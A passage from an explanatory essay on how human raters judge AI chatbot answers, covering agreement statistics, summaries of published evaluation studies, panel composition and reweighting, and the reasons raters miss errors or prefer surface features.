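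Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided scores. For these two raters it is 0.91. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found AC1 close to the raw agreement when raters agreed on only one of the two categories. AC1 avoids the paradox, but 0.91 suggests strong agreement even though these raters never flagged the same answer. With results this lopsided, the four numbers in the table are more useful than any agreement statistic.

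Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It replaces *p*ₒ with the share of rater pairs who gave an answer the same score, averaged over all the answers. If seven raters split four to three on an answer, for example, 9 of the 21 pairs agree, or 43%. It calculates *p*ₑ by squaring each score's share of all the ratings and adding up the squares.

In its usual form, Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so a 3 and a 4 count as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 4. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends measures that take account of the distance between scores. One is Krippendorff's alpha:

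α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between raters on the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared distances, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 4. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which helps when raters see different questions or skip some.

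### Seven experts on artery disease

Cherif and colleagues compared VERA, a chatbot they had built to explain peripheral artery disease (PAD) in plain language, with free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. PAD restricts blood flow to the legs. Each system answered ten common questions, such as "What medicines are used to treat PAD?", which gave 40 answers. Seven experts from the research team (two surgeons, three surgeons in training and two specialist nurses) scored every answer for accuracy and completeness. They worked independently and did not see which system had written each answer, but they may have recognised VERA's answers, which were short and ended with an offer of more detail.

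The published averages, quartiles and standard deviations are detailed enough to reconstruct the experts' scores:

| System | Mean accuracy (1–4) | Accuracy scores of 1 or 2 | Mean completeness (1–4) | Median US school grade needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | 3.30 | 18 of 70 | 1.99 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 3.73 | 2 of 70 | 3.66 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.66 | 4 of 70 | 3.54 | 9.0 |
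| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.51 | 4 of 70 | 3.23 | 8.0 |

Accuracy scores were near the ceiling, with 90% of them either 3 or 4. Fleiss' kappa was −0.006 for accuracy and 0.208 for completeness.

Pairs of experts gave the same score about as often for accuracy (50% of the time) as for completeness (47%). The agreement expected by chance differed more. It was 50% for accuracy, because two thirds of the accuracy scores were 4, but only 33% for completeness, because those scores were more spread out.

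The accuracy kappa means that one expert's score for an answer did not help predict another expert's score. It does not show that the answers were inaccurate or the experts careless. If all 40 answers had been equally accurate, kappa would have been about zero even with excellent raters, because there would have been no real differences for them to agree on.

However, equal accuracy does not fit all the results. On VERA's answer about medicines, four experts chose "partially correct" and three chose "completely correct". Because they read the same answer, either some of them missed an error or they disagreed about what counts as one. VERA also received 18 of the 28 low accuracy scores, where an even split would have given it seven.

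Some experts may have marked VERA down for accuracy because its answers left things out. That would be a halo effect in reverse, or a reasonable reading of "partially correct". Or the simpler answers may have contained more mistakes. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Asking the experts to mark the sentences they thought were wrong would have helped.

Cherif and colleagues' conclusion that VERA was easier to read "without loss of accuracy" is too strong. The four systems' accuracy scores differed significantly overall (*p* = 0.02), and the gap between VERA and ChatGPT narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.06). With ten questions, this is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the systems were equally accurate.

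The completeness result is much more reliable than a kappa of 0.208 suggests. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.52 for completeness and 0.01 for accuracy. The experts often differed by a point on how incomplete an answer was, but they mostly agreed on which answers were less complete. VERA's average completeness score was also far below the others.

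Systems can sometimes be compared reliably even when raters disagree about single answers, because averaging can cancel out differences between raters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, agreement on the coherence of individual summaries was only 0.22, but when the researchers split the study in half, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. However, that study averaged over many raters, while Cherif and colleagues had seven.

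The study's measures of clarity did not involve patients. One was a checklist for patient leaflets, on which all four systems scored 100% for understandability, so it could not distinguish between them. The others were readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length. VERA scored best on these, but a short sentence can still confuse someone who has just learned that they have the disease.

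### Scoring against a reference answer

Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, reported far higher agreement. They wrote 15 questions with reference answers, which they revised over three rounds until all the investigators accepted them. Two investigators practised scoring together, then independently scored 75 answers from five chatbots against the references. Their weighted kappas were 0.876 for accuracy and 0.908 for completeness. Weighted kappa penalises near misses less than Fleiss' kappa does.

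The reference answers and the practice probably helped a lot, because both investigators were looking for the same points. There were also larger differences between the answers for them to agree on. The investigators scored 63% of all answers as completely accurate, but the share ranged from 33% for Gemini to 93% for Claude. Weighting probably had little effect on the agreement about accuracy, since no answer ended up with the lowest of the three scores.

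This agreement shows that two people applied a reference consistently. If the reference was out of date or left out a good point, both would have made the same mistake. (The panel that approved the references also wrote the questions.)

The accuracy and completeness scores also overlapped. To count as completely accurate, an answer needed every essential point in the reference, so an omission could lower its accuracy score even if everything in the answer was true. To get the top completeness score, an answer had to add useful information beyond what was in the reference, which favours longer answers.

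### What patients disliked

In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) asked patients in Germany to rate chatbot answers to questions about rheumatic diseases. The chatbots used medical guidelines and gave 6,291 answers over five months. Users rated 2,671 of them with a "like" or a "dislike", and 92.9% of these ratings were likes.

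Users who disliked an answer could choose a main reason. The results list the most common one, chosen for 125 of the 190 dislikes, as "insufficient". Wilhelmi and colleagues interpret this as a lack of detail, which would make it a complaint about completeness. But the options they describe included both "lack of detail" and "insufficient clarity", so some of these users may have meant that the answer was hard to follow. Written comments often asked for more depth, which supports the researchers' interpretation but doesn't confirm it.

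Judgements of clarity depended heavily on who made them. In a survey of 602 users, 84% agreed that the answers were easy to understand. Two rheumatologists rated whether a sample of 100 answers was ready for patients to read, and gave the top score to 93% and 86% of them. A language model that judged all the answers gave the top score to only 22%.

The same model rated 6.0% of the answers as incorrect, meaning they contained major errors. Its correctness ratings agreed fairly well with those of the two rheumatologists, with values of 0.82 and 0.74 on AC2, the version of Gwet's statistic for ordered ratings. The researchers interpreted these values using verbal labels designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes such labels as inappropriate for Gwet's AC1.

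If the answers that users rated were incorrect as often as the rest, about 160 of them had major errors. Users disliked 190 answers, but 125 of those dislikes were for being "insufficient", so at most 65 were mainly for factual inaccuracy. Users therefore probably missed most of the errors, or noticed them and did not say so. Some users did notice errors. For example, one chatbot relied on an outdated guideline and told a user that no drugs of a certain class were approved for a form of spinal arthritis, and a user listed two approved ones in a comment.

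## How the make-up of the panel changes the result

Suppose that in the invented study, lay raters prefer A's answers in 70% of their comparisons on professional judgement, and experts prefer them in 40%. Which system wins then depends on how many of each the researchers recruit. If every rater makes the same number of comparisons, A's overall win rate is

*W* = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are A's win rates among lay raters and experts, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' shares of the panel. (With more groups, there is one such term for each.)

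| Lay raters | Experts | Calculation | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 40 | 0.33 × 70% + 0.67 × 40% | 50% |
| 15 | 45 | 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% | 47.5% |

Neither the lay raters' views nor the experts' views change across the three rows. Researchers who wanted B to win would only need to recruit more than 40 experts.

### Ways in which raters differ

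Subject knowledge is the most obvious difference between raters, but it is not the only one that matters.

| Difference | What it helps a rater judge |
|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Whether the statements are true, and whether anything important is missing |
| Experience with AI | Whether the answer contains mistakes that language models often make, such as invented references |
| Age and culture | Whether the tone, examples and assumptions suit people like the rater |
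| Stake in the answer | Whether it meets the need that prompted the question |

People without subject knowledge may apply a different standard from experts, even when they agree with each other. *Rating Roulette* (2025) analysed ratings of summaries by experts and paid online workers. The workers agreed with each other moderately on every criterion, with alphas of 0.48 to 0.51, but their agreement with experts was never above 0.247. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also compared crowd and expert ratings of summaries, and it suggests a reason. The crowd did not separate the four criteria, so they may have given their general impression four times, as the halo effect would predict. On consistency (whether a summary sticks to the facts in its source), the alpha between crowd and experts was −0.35, which is worse than chance.

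Lay raters can also miss something even when researchers ask them to look for it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had a language model reply to people who had posted online about their troubles. It wrote one reply with no special instructions, one as a friend and one as a therapist. Two raters from a university counselling programme marked ways that the replies endorsed the poster's version of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Of the 30 instances that both trained raters marked, only 18 were spotted by a majority of lay raters. The 94 lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, although friend-style replies generally contain more endorsement.

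The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Counting only the instances that both of them marked should have left the clearer cases, but lay raters still missed 40% of those. Endorsement is not always a fault, though, because the writer is sometimes right.

A rater can know a subject thoroughly and still not know how language models go wrong. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. Only one of them set out to check whether the references were real. The researchers then gave them a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors, and at least five found invented or incorrect references. (A second look might have helped even without the checklist.)

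In an earlier stage of the same project, two scientists and a developer of language models described the problems they saw in 68 answers. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. A panel of scientists alone would probably have missed some of the problems the developer noticed.

Having a stake in the answer is harder to replace with training. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people saw in others' posts with those the writers themselves reported. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. People from the writer's own group did only slightly better than people from other groups, identifying 29% of the reported emotions rather than 24%, averaged across emotions. Raters face a similar problem when they guess whether an answer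 would help a stranger, although this study did not involve rating answers.

### Three doctors and 70 questions about drugs

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared raters with different amounts of experience. Their study used 70 consecutive questions that staff had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Nearly all were about a particular patient, and many asked how drugs would interact. The centre's physicians had answered each question at the time, and the researchers also put it to ChatGPT 3.5.

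Three doctors then judged the answers independently. The "beginner" had one year of professional experience, the "advanced" evaluator had four, and the "expert", a specialist in clinical pharmacology, had 23. They saw the two answers to each question unlabelled and in random order. For each pair they chose the better answer, and for each answer they recorded whether they had found any false information.

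| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 68 of 70 (97.1%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| Found an error in the physicians' answer | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |
| Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 39 of 70 (55.7%) |

The evaluators agreed almost completely about which answers were better (alpha 0.943), but much less about which contained errors (alpha 0.486). The expert found errors in 16 more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did, so the two doctors disagreed about whether there was an error in at least 16 answers.

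The first alpha depends on how the researchers recorded the choices. The choices give an alpha of 0.943 if each is recorded as "answer A" or "answer B", with the answers in random order, so that two raters would agree half the time by chance. If each were recorded as "physician" or "ChatGPT", the same choices would give an alpha of about −0.01 because of the kappa paradox again, since nearly all of them were "physician".

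The agreement about preference might have had little to do with accuracy. The evaluators could tell which answers came from ChatGPT in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases, so the blinding had failed, and a doctor who distrusted chatbots could have acted on that distrust. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. All three evaluators were authors of the study. On the other hand, some of ChatGPT's mistakes were serious. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A doctor would not need to be biased to prefer the other answer. (ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared, so the result says little about current systems.)

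The disagreement about errors also has several possible causes. Some evaluators may have missed false statements. Their comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as an error, and some may have done so more often than others. The study had no independent list of the errors, so the expert's higher numbers could include correct statements that the expert rejected.

Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that the number of errors each evaluator found reflected their expertise, since the expert found the most. The other results do not fit this conclusion well, because the beginner found errors in nine more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator, who had three more years of experience.

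With one person at each level, the study cannot separate expertise from personal habit. The difference between the expert and the beginner is the sum of two things:

difference in errors found = effect of expertise + difference between these two people

The beginner or the expert might also be stricter, more patient or quicker to call an omission an error. The study measured only the combined effect of expertise and these personal differences, and adding more questions would only measure that combined effect more precisely. To separate the two, researchers need several people at each level of expertise. Suppose five specialists had found errors in 22, 27, 31, 36 and 39 of ChatGPT's answers. The beginner's 32 would be ordinary for a specialist, and the gap of seven between the beginner and the expert would be weak evidence that expertise mattered.

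Even one person's choices can vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. They were choosing the answer they would rather receive. Doctors checking facts about drugs may be more consistent, but a single rater's result still includes some of this variation.

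### Age and the HUMAINE study

Most small studies have too few raters to show how preferences differ by age or culture. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe a much larger study, HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 people through Prolific in the United States and United Kingdom. The researchers set recruitment targets for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. (All three researchers work for Prolific, which benefits if careful recruitment turns out to matter.)

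Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner, and could call a tie on any of these judgments. The study covered 28 models.

Age made more difference than ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, did better with older people.

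Changes in rank can exaggerate changes in opinion. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in preference, or chance, could move a model several places. But chance would have affected the rankings by ethnicity and politics too, and those moved about half as much. The difference by age therefore looks real, but it may come from the topics participants chose rather than their taste in answers. If older people asked about different things, they may have preferred a different model because it was better at those topics. A small study that gives everyone the same questions avoids this problem.

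Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. So in at least 55% of comparisons they had an overall favourite but rated the models equal on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little basis for judging safety. The second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the ties, since someone who asks for a recipe will rarely learn how a model handles a dangerous request. If so, researchers who want to compare safety need questions that test it, whoever their raters are.

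Ties also varied with age. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie on the overall winner in 9.7% of comparisons, and people aged 55 and over did so in 12.5%. On task performance, the figures were 32% and 39%. On communication style, every age group called ties in between 17% and 20% of comparisons. A study that drops ties will therefore discard a slightly larger share of older raters' judgements.

### Reporting by group and reweighting

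The simplest way to deal with differences between groups is to report each group's result separately. If readers know that A won 70% of lay raters' comparisons and 40% of experts', they can see the disagreement and work out the result for any mix of the two groups.

Researchers who want a single figure can reweight the results to match a stated population. They use the formula at the start of this section, but replace each group's share of the panel with its share of the population. Suppose 95% of the systems' users will be lay people and 5% will be experts. A's reweighted win rate is then 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 40% = 68.5%, whether the panel had 45 lay raters or 15.

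Matching the panel to a population only makes sense if the researchers name the population and have a reason for choosing it. Current users, future users and all adults might give three different results. If a question needs expert knowledge, it may also be wrong to give experts 5% of the weight just because they are 5% of the users.

Neither method helps much when a group has only a few people. Suppose three of the 60 raters in the invented study are aged 55 or over. Each makes five comparisons on opinion questions, and they prefer A in nine of the 15. A's win rate in this group is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 85%. The interval should be even wider, because only three people made the 15 choices.

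Reweighting would carry this uncertainty into the main result. If people aged 55 and over are 35% of the population, each of the three older raters would count for 11.7% of the total, and each of the 57 younger ones for 1.1%. If one older rater switched from always preferring A to always preferring B, A's overall win rate would fall by 11.7 percentage points.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. If *v* is each rater's share of the total weight and ratings vary about as much in one group as in the other, the reweighted panel is about as precise as an equally weighted panel of 1/Σ*v*² people. Here that is 1/(3 × 0.117² + 57 × 0.0114²), or about 21, although the researchers recruited 60. They still know very little about older raters.

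Very large studies can also end up with small groups when they combine characteristics. HUMAINE had only 26 observations from Black supporters of the Reform UK party. Petrova and colleagues examined how ethnicity and politics combined to affect tie rates, and the largest effect in their whole analysis was 8.5 percentage points, in the UK data. They warn that such small groups may have inflated this effect.

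The rankings come from a statistical model that estimates an overall strength for each system and an adjustment for each group, then weights the adjustments by census figures. The method, called partial pooling, pulls uncertain adjustments towards zero. This stops a few unusual people from having a large effect, but only by assuming that a small group resembles everyone else until there is enough evidence otherwise.

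### What experts and lay users look for

Raters also differ in what they think a good answer is. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed five dietitians, five maths teachers and eight lay users who had consulted a dietitian or had a tutor. Each participant read requests for help, such as a question about whether a sweet cereal suited someone trying to control their blood sugar, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three language models and revised their criteria.

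The experts' criteria were more specific than the lay users'. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre and protein, while a lay user wanted high-fibre foods. Dietitians also wanted the model to ask about things like the person's age or medicines before giving advice.

Lay users cared more about presentation, asking for short answers, bullet points, clear headings and, in maths, diagrams. They also thought of practical matters, and one wanted the answer to compare prices. All five maths teachers wrote criteria about accuracy before they saw any answers, but only one of the four lay users in maths did.

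The lay users may still have cared about accuracy but taken it for granted, or not known enough to say what an accurate answer would contain. The criteria people write down in advance depend partly on what comes to mind. Experts in both fields, for example, added criteria about formatting once they had seen some answers.

Experts can also want opposite things. Some of the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study wanted full technical detail, while others found answers with that much detail too wordy. Some liked getting "I don't know" as an answer, and others found it frustrating.

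Experts' agreement can depend on how concrete the criterion is, so replacing lay raters with experts will not make up for a vague one. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to judge 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts agreed well on how much practical advice the supporter gave, which anyone can point to in the text (a median weighted kappa of 0.77). They agreed much less on whether the reply showed understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences (0.29).

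### Experts, intended users or both

Using only experts makes the most sense when errors are dangerous and hard to spot. A patient who reads that insulin is a painkiller may have no reason to doubt it. But experts are expensive, so expert panels are usually small, and one unusual expert can change the result. Experts may also fail to notice that an answer would confuse a beginner.

The argument for using only intended users as raters is that the answers are for them. On questions of taste, an expert's preference has no special authority. Users also know what they can afford, how much they will read and which words they don't understand. However, they may rate a confident but wrong answer highly, and researchers may need many of them to get a stable score. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited through Prolific rated 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five raters per answer.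 Agreement between each person's scores and the average of the others' was low (alpha = 0.320).

Sometimes the experts are the intended users. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, physicians submitted 68 of the 70 questions, so the beginner was probably more like many of the people asking than the expert was.

For most questions of professional judgement, it seems best to use both experts and users and give them separate tasks. Experts can list what a good answer must contain and check the answers for errors and omissions, while users judge whether they understand an answer and could act on it. That way, experts don't spend time scoring qualities that users can judge better. Szymanski and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which experts set criteria at the start and lay users test the answers later, but they had not tried it.

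The drawback of separate tasks is that their results can conflict. If experts find A more accurate and users find B clearer, researchers can't say which system is better without deciding how much each quality matters. They can at least decide this before they see the data. For example, they might exclude any answer in which most of the experts find a dangerous error, let users choose between the systems on the remaining questions, and report how many answers they excluded from each system. Averaging everyone's scores also gives weight to each group's judgments, but the weight depends on how many people happen to be in each group.

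### Who volunteers

Small studies often use convenience samples, made up of people the researchers can easily reach. Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited their ten scientists as unpaid volunteers through internal networks at one NASA research centre. Szymanski and colleagues found their lay users through social and university networks and in the local community, and seven of the eight had a degree. People like these may be good at explaining what they want from an answer, but they are not typical of everyone who asks a chatbot about food.

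Volunteering can bias the result even if the researchers invite a representative group. Suppose 30% of doctors are enthusiastic about AI and prefer system A in 70% of comparisons, while the other 70% of doctors prefer it in 40%. Among all doctors, A's win rate is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 40% = 49%. If enthusiasts are three times as likely to accept the invitation, they make up 0.90/(0.90 + 0.70), or 56%, of the panel, and A's win rate rises to about 57%. Inviting ten times as many doctors would narrow the confidence interval, but the result would still be about 57% instead of 49%.

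Paying raters makes a study less dependent on enthusiasts, but it brings in a different self-selected group. Petrova and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena because its visitors choose to take part. HUMAINE's recruitment targets are an improvement, but all its participants had also chosen to join Prolific. People over 55 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. Reweighting by age gives their answers more weight but doesn't correct for this difference.

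Reweighting can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured and whose share of the population they know, so it is worth asking raters how often they use chatbots and what they think of them, preferably before they see any answers. Researchers should also report how they found people, how many they invited and how many accepted. If 16 of 400 invited doctors took part, readers should know that the panel represents the 4% who were willing.

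## Why preference and accuracy come apart

A panel may consist of exactly the right people and still prefer the less accurate of two answers. Suppose someone asks whether to repair or replace an old boiler. Answer A is accurate but plain. Answer B has neat headings and a confident tone, and explains how to choose an installer. It also claims that a new boiler would pay for itself in two years, when it would really take fifteen. A rater might prefer B because they:

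- didn't know that the claim about two years was false
- assumed that anyone who wrote so neatly and confidently must know about boilers
- noticed the mistake, but needed an installer and found B more useful anyway.

If B had got the figure right, the two answers would have been equally accurate, and a rater who had to pick one would have needed a reason other than accuracy.

Raters make a mistake when they miss an error or treat neat headings as evidence that a claim is true. But they can legitimately prefer headings because they make an answer easier to read, or choose the more useful answer despite noticing an error in it. Choosing between two equally accurate answers isn't a mistake either, but researchers would be wrong to treat that choice as evidence about accuracy.

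Researchers can't tell from a win rate which of these reasons raters had, but they could find out by pointing out the error and letting raters choose again. A rater who switches to A had made a mistake by their own standards, while one who stays with B cares more about something other than the error.

### Raters miss errors

Researchers can measure how often people miss errors by adding some to what they read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and an explanation of the verdict. Some of the explanations were sound. The researchers had edited the rest so that they left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

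| Explanation | Workers who said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Left out a step | 39.4% |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% |
| Invented a detail | 66.3% |

Workers had the most trouble noticing omissions, such as the missing expiry date in the patent answer. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would not be a mistake. On a seven-point scale, workers who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 from those who had read a sound explanation. Those who noticed the error averaged 1.99.

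Workers who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error. They may have read an argument less carefully when they liked its conclusion. Or finding an error may have made them less likely to agree with the verdict, since they answered the question about errors first. If the first explanation is right, then on questions of opinion, a panel will miss more of a system's mistakes when the system's answers match the panel's views.

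Giving raters time to look things up does not always help them spot wrong answers. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it.

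The freelancers' final answers were right on about 74% of the questions. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done just as well by always accepting its answer. The questions were hard for people without training, and a lawyer or surgeon would have known better where to look.

Raters also cannot rely on wrong answers looking wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined confident answers from an Apple model that runs on the user's device. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a program that used only features a reader could see would have identified the wrong one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

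### Surface features stand in for quality

It is hard to tell from ordinary answers whether raters are responding to surface features or to content, because a longer answer often contains more useful information, and a system that uses technical terms correctly may know more about the subject.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and change as little else as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair.

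People clearly favoured lists but split about evenly on flattery. Across all five features, they were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version (an average correlation of −0.12). In an existing collection of human choices between ordinary answers, people chose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one of the two used it. Jargon did worse in the rewritten pairs, which suggests that some of its appeal in ordinary answers comes from the content that goes with it.

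So raters who prefer long or technical answers have not necessarily been fooled. However, these participants may have been more careful than the average rater, because most had passed a test for work on AI tasks and had to explain each choice in writing. They also saw the exaggerated feature next to a version without it.

It can be difficult to tell whether a rater who prefers a list is making a mistake. Someone following a recipe has good reason to want numbered steps. If they also think the numbers make the recipe more likely to work, they are wrong, but they would choose the same answer without that belief.

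### Raters want other things as well

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of rankings based on people's choices between models, reports that even on questions with one correct answer, people picked that answer only 74% of the time. When both answers to a maths problem were correct, people's preferences were linked to the style of explanation.

Some of the people who picked a wrong answer probably didn't notice that it was wrong. Others may have had good reasons. A student who wants to learn a method might choose a clear explanation with a slip in the last line over a correct number with no explanation. (A language model decided which answers were correct, so some of the 26% may be its mistakes.)

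How much accuracy matters also depends on how serious the error is. An answer about the history of coffee may still be the better one if it gets a date wrong by a year, but an answer about medicines that gets a dose wrong by a factor of ten is useless, however well it reads. A rater who noticed the wrong dose would hardly ever prefer that answer, so when raters choose an answer with a serious error, they are more likely to have missed the error.

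### Choosing between equally accurate answers

Raters often see no difference in quality between two answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared 96 pairs of answers and marked 39 pairs as equally good. In the other 57 pairs, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%).

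If these people had been forced to choose and had picked at random in the 39 tied pairs, their judgement would have been no worse, but they would have agreed with the correctness scores about 63% of the time, even if the scores favoured one answer in every pair.

Forcing raters to choose can also make the less accurate system win. Suppose that in the invented study, the two answers are equally accurate in 200 of the 300 comparisons on factual questions. In the other 100, A is more accurate 60 times and B 40 times. Raters always choose the more accurate answer when there is one, and otherwise choose B 60% of the time because its layout is better. B then wins 160 comparisons and A wins 140.

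| | Comparisons | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B more accurate | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Equally accurate | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 140 | 160 |

Raters prefer B in 53% of the comparisons, although A is more accurate and no rater has made a mistake. They care more about accuracy than about layout, but layout decides twice as many comparisons as accuracy does.

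### How missed errors hide a difference

Missed errors are a problem even when raters judge accuracy directly. Suppose raters flag each answer they think contains an error. The detection rate *d* is the share of answers with an error that they flag. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of correct answers that they flag. If *e* is the share of a system's answers that really contain an error, the share that raters flag is

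*a* = *de* + *f*(1 − *e*)

Suppose raters flag 60% of the answers that contain errors and 10% of those that don't. System A makes errors in 10% of its answers and system B in 30%.

| | True error rate | Errors detected | False alarms | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.60 × 10% = 6% | 0.10 × 90% = 9% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 0.60 × 30% = 18% | 0.10 × 70% = 7% | 25% |

B still looks worse, but by 10 percentage points instead of the true 20. When raters have the same detection and false alarm rates for both systems, the apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by *d* − *f*, here 0.5. Raters also flag a larger number of A's correct answers than of its wrong ones, because A has many more correct answers.

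*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. Now suppose that B writes more fluently than A, and that this cuts the detection rate for B's answers to 30%. Raters then detect errors in only 9% of B's answers, so its apparent error rate is 9% + 7% = 16%. B makes three times as many errors as A but appears almost equally accurate. If the detection rate fell to 25%, B's apparent error rate would be 14.5%, slightly lower than A's.

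False alarms can also hide the difference in accuracy. If raters still detect 60% of the errors from both systems, but A's cautious wording makes them suspicious and doubles its false alarm rate to 20%, A's apparent error rate is 24% (6% from real errors and 18% from false alarms), against 25% for B.

A similar calculation works for comparisons. Suppose one answer is accurate and the other contains an error. Raters who notice the error choose the accurate answer, and the rest go by style. If *s* is the share of those remaining raters who prefer the accurate answer's style, the accurate answer wins

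*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*

of the time. With a detection rate of 60% and 40% of the others preferring its style, it wins 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76% of comparisons. With a detection rate of 30% and only 20% preferring its style, it wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%, and the answer with the error wins the other 56%.

### Planting answers

Researchers can estimate the detection and false alarm rates by including some answers that they already know to be right or wrong. They might take an accurate answer, have an expert check every statement in it, and make a second version with one false statement. The share of the wrong answers that raters flag is an estimate of *d*, and the share of the right ones that they flag is an estimate of *f*. The researchers can then work backwards from the apparent error rate:

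*e* = (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

This gives (15% − 10%)/(60% − 10%) = 10% for A and (16% − 10%)/(30% − 10%) = 30% for the fluent version of B, which are the true error rates. But each system needs planted answers in its own style. If the researchers had used A's detection rate for B, they would have estimated B's error rate at 12% instead of 30%.

The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as the real ones. Park and colleagues' workers flagged 39.4% of explanations that left out an important step, 66.3% of those with invented details, and 15.5% of sound ones. If 30% of a system's explanations left out an important step and the rest were sound, similar workers would flag 0.394 × 30% + 0.155 × 70%, or about 22.7%. Researchers who had planted only invented details would then estimate the error rate as (22.7% − 15.5%)/(66.3% − 15.5%), or about 14%, less than half the true rate. Omissions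 were the most common kind of error in the unedited model explanations that Park and colleagues examined.

The correction also needs many planted answers to be precise. Suppose each of the 60 raters in the invented study judges one planted wrong answer in B's style, and 18 of them flag it. The detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 42%. B's true error rate would be 60% if the true detection rate were 20%, and 19% if it were 42%. The researchers would know that the raw figure of 16% was too low, but not by how much.

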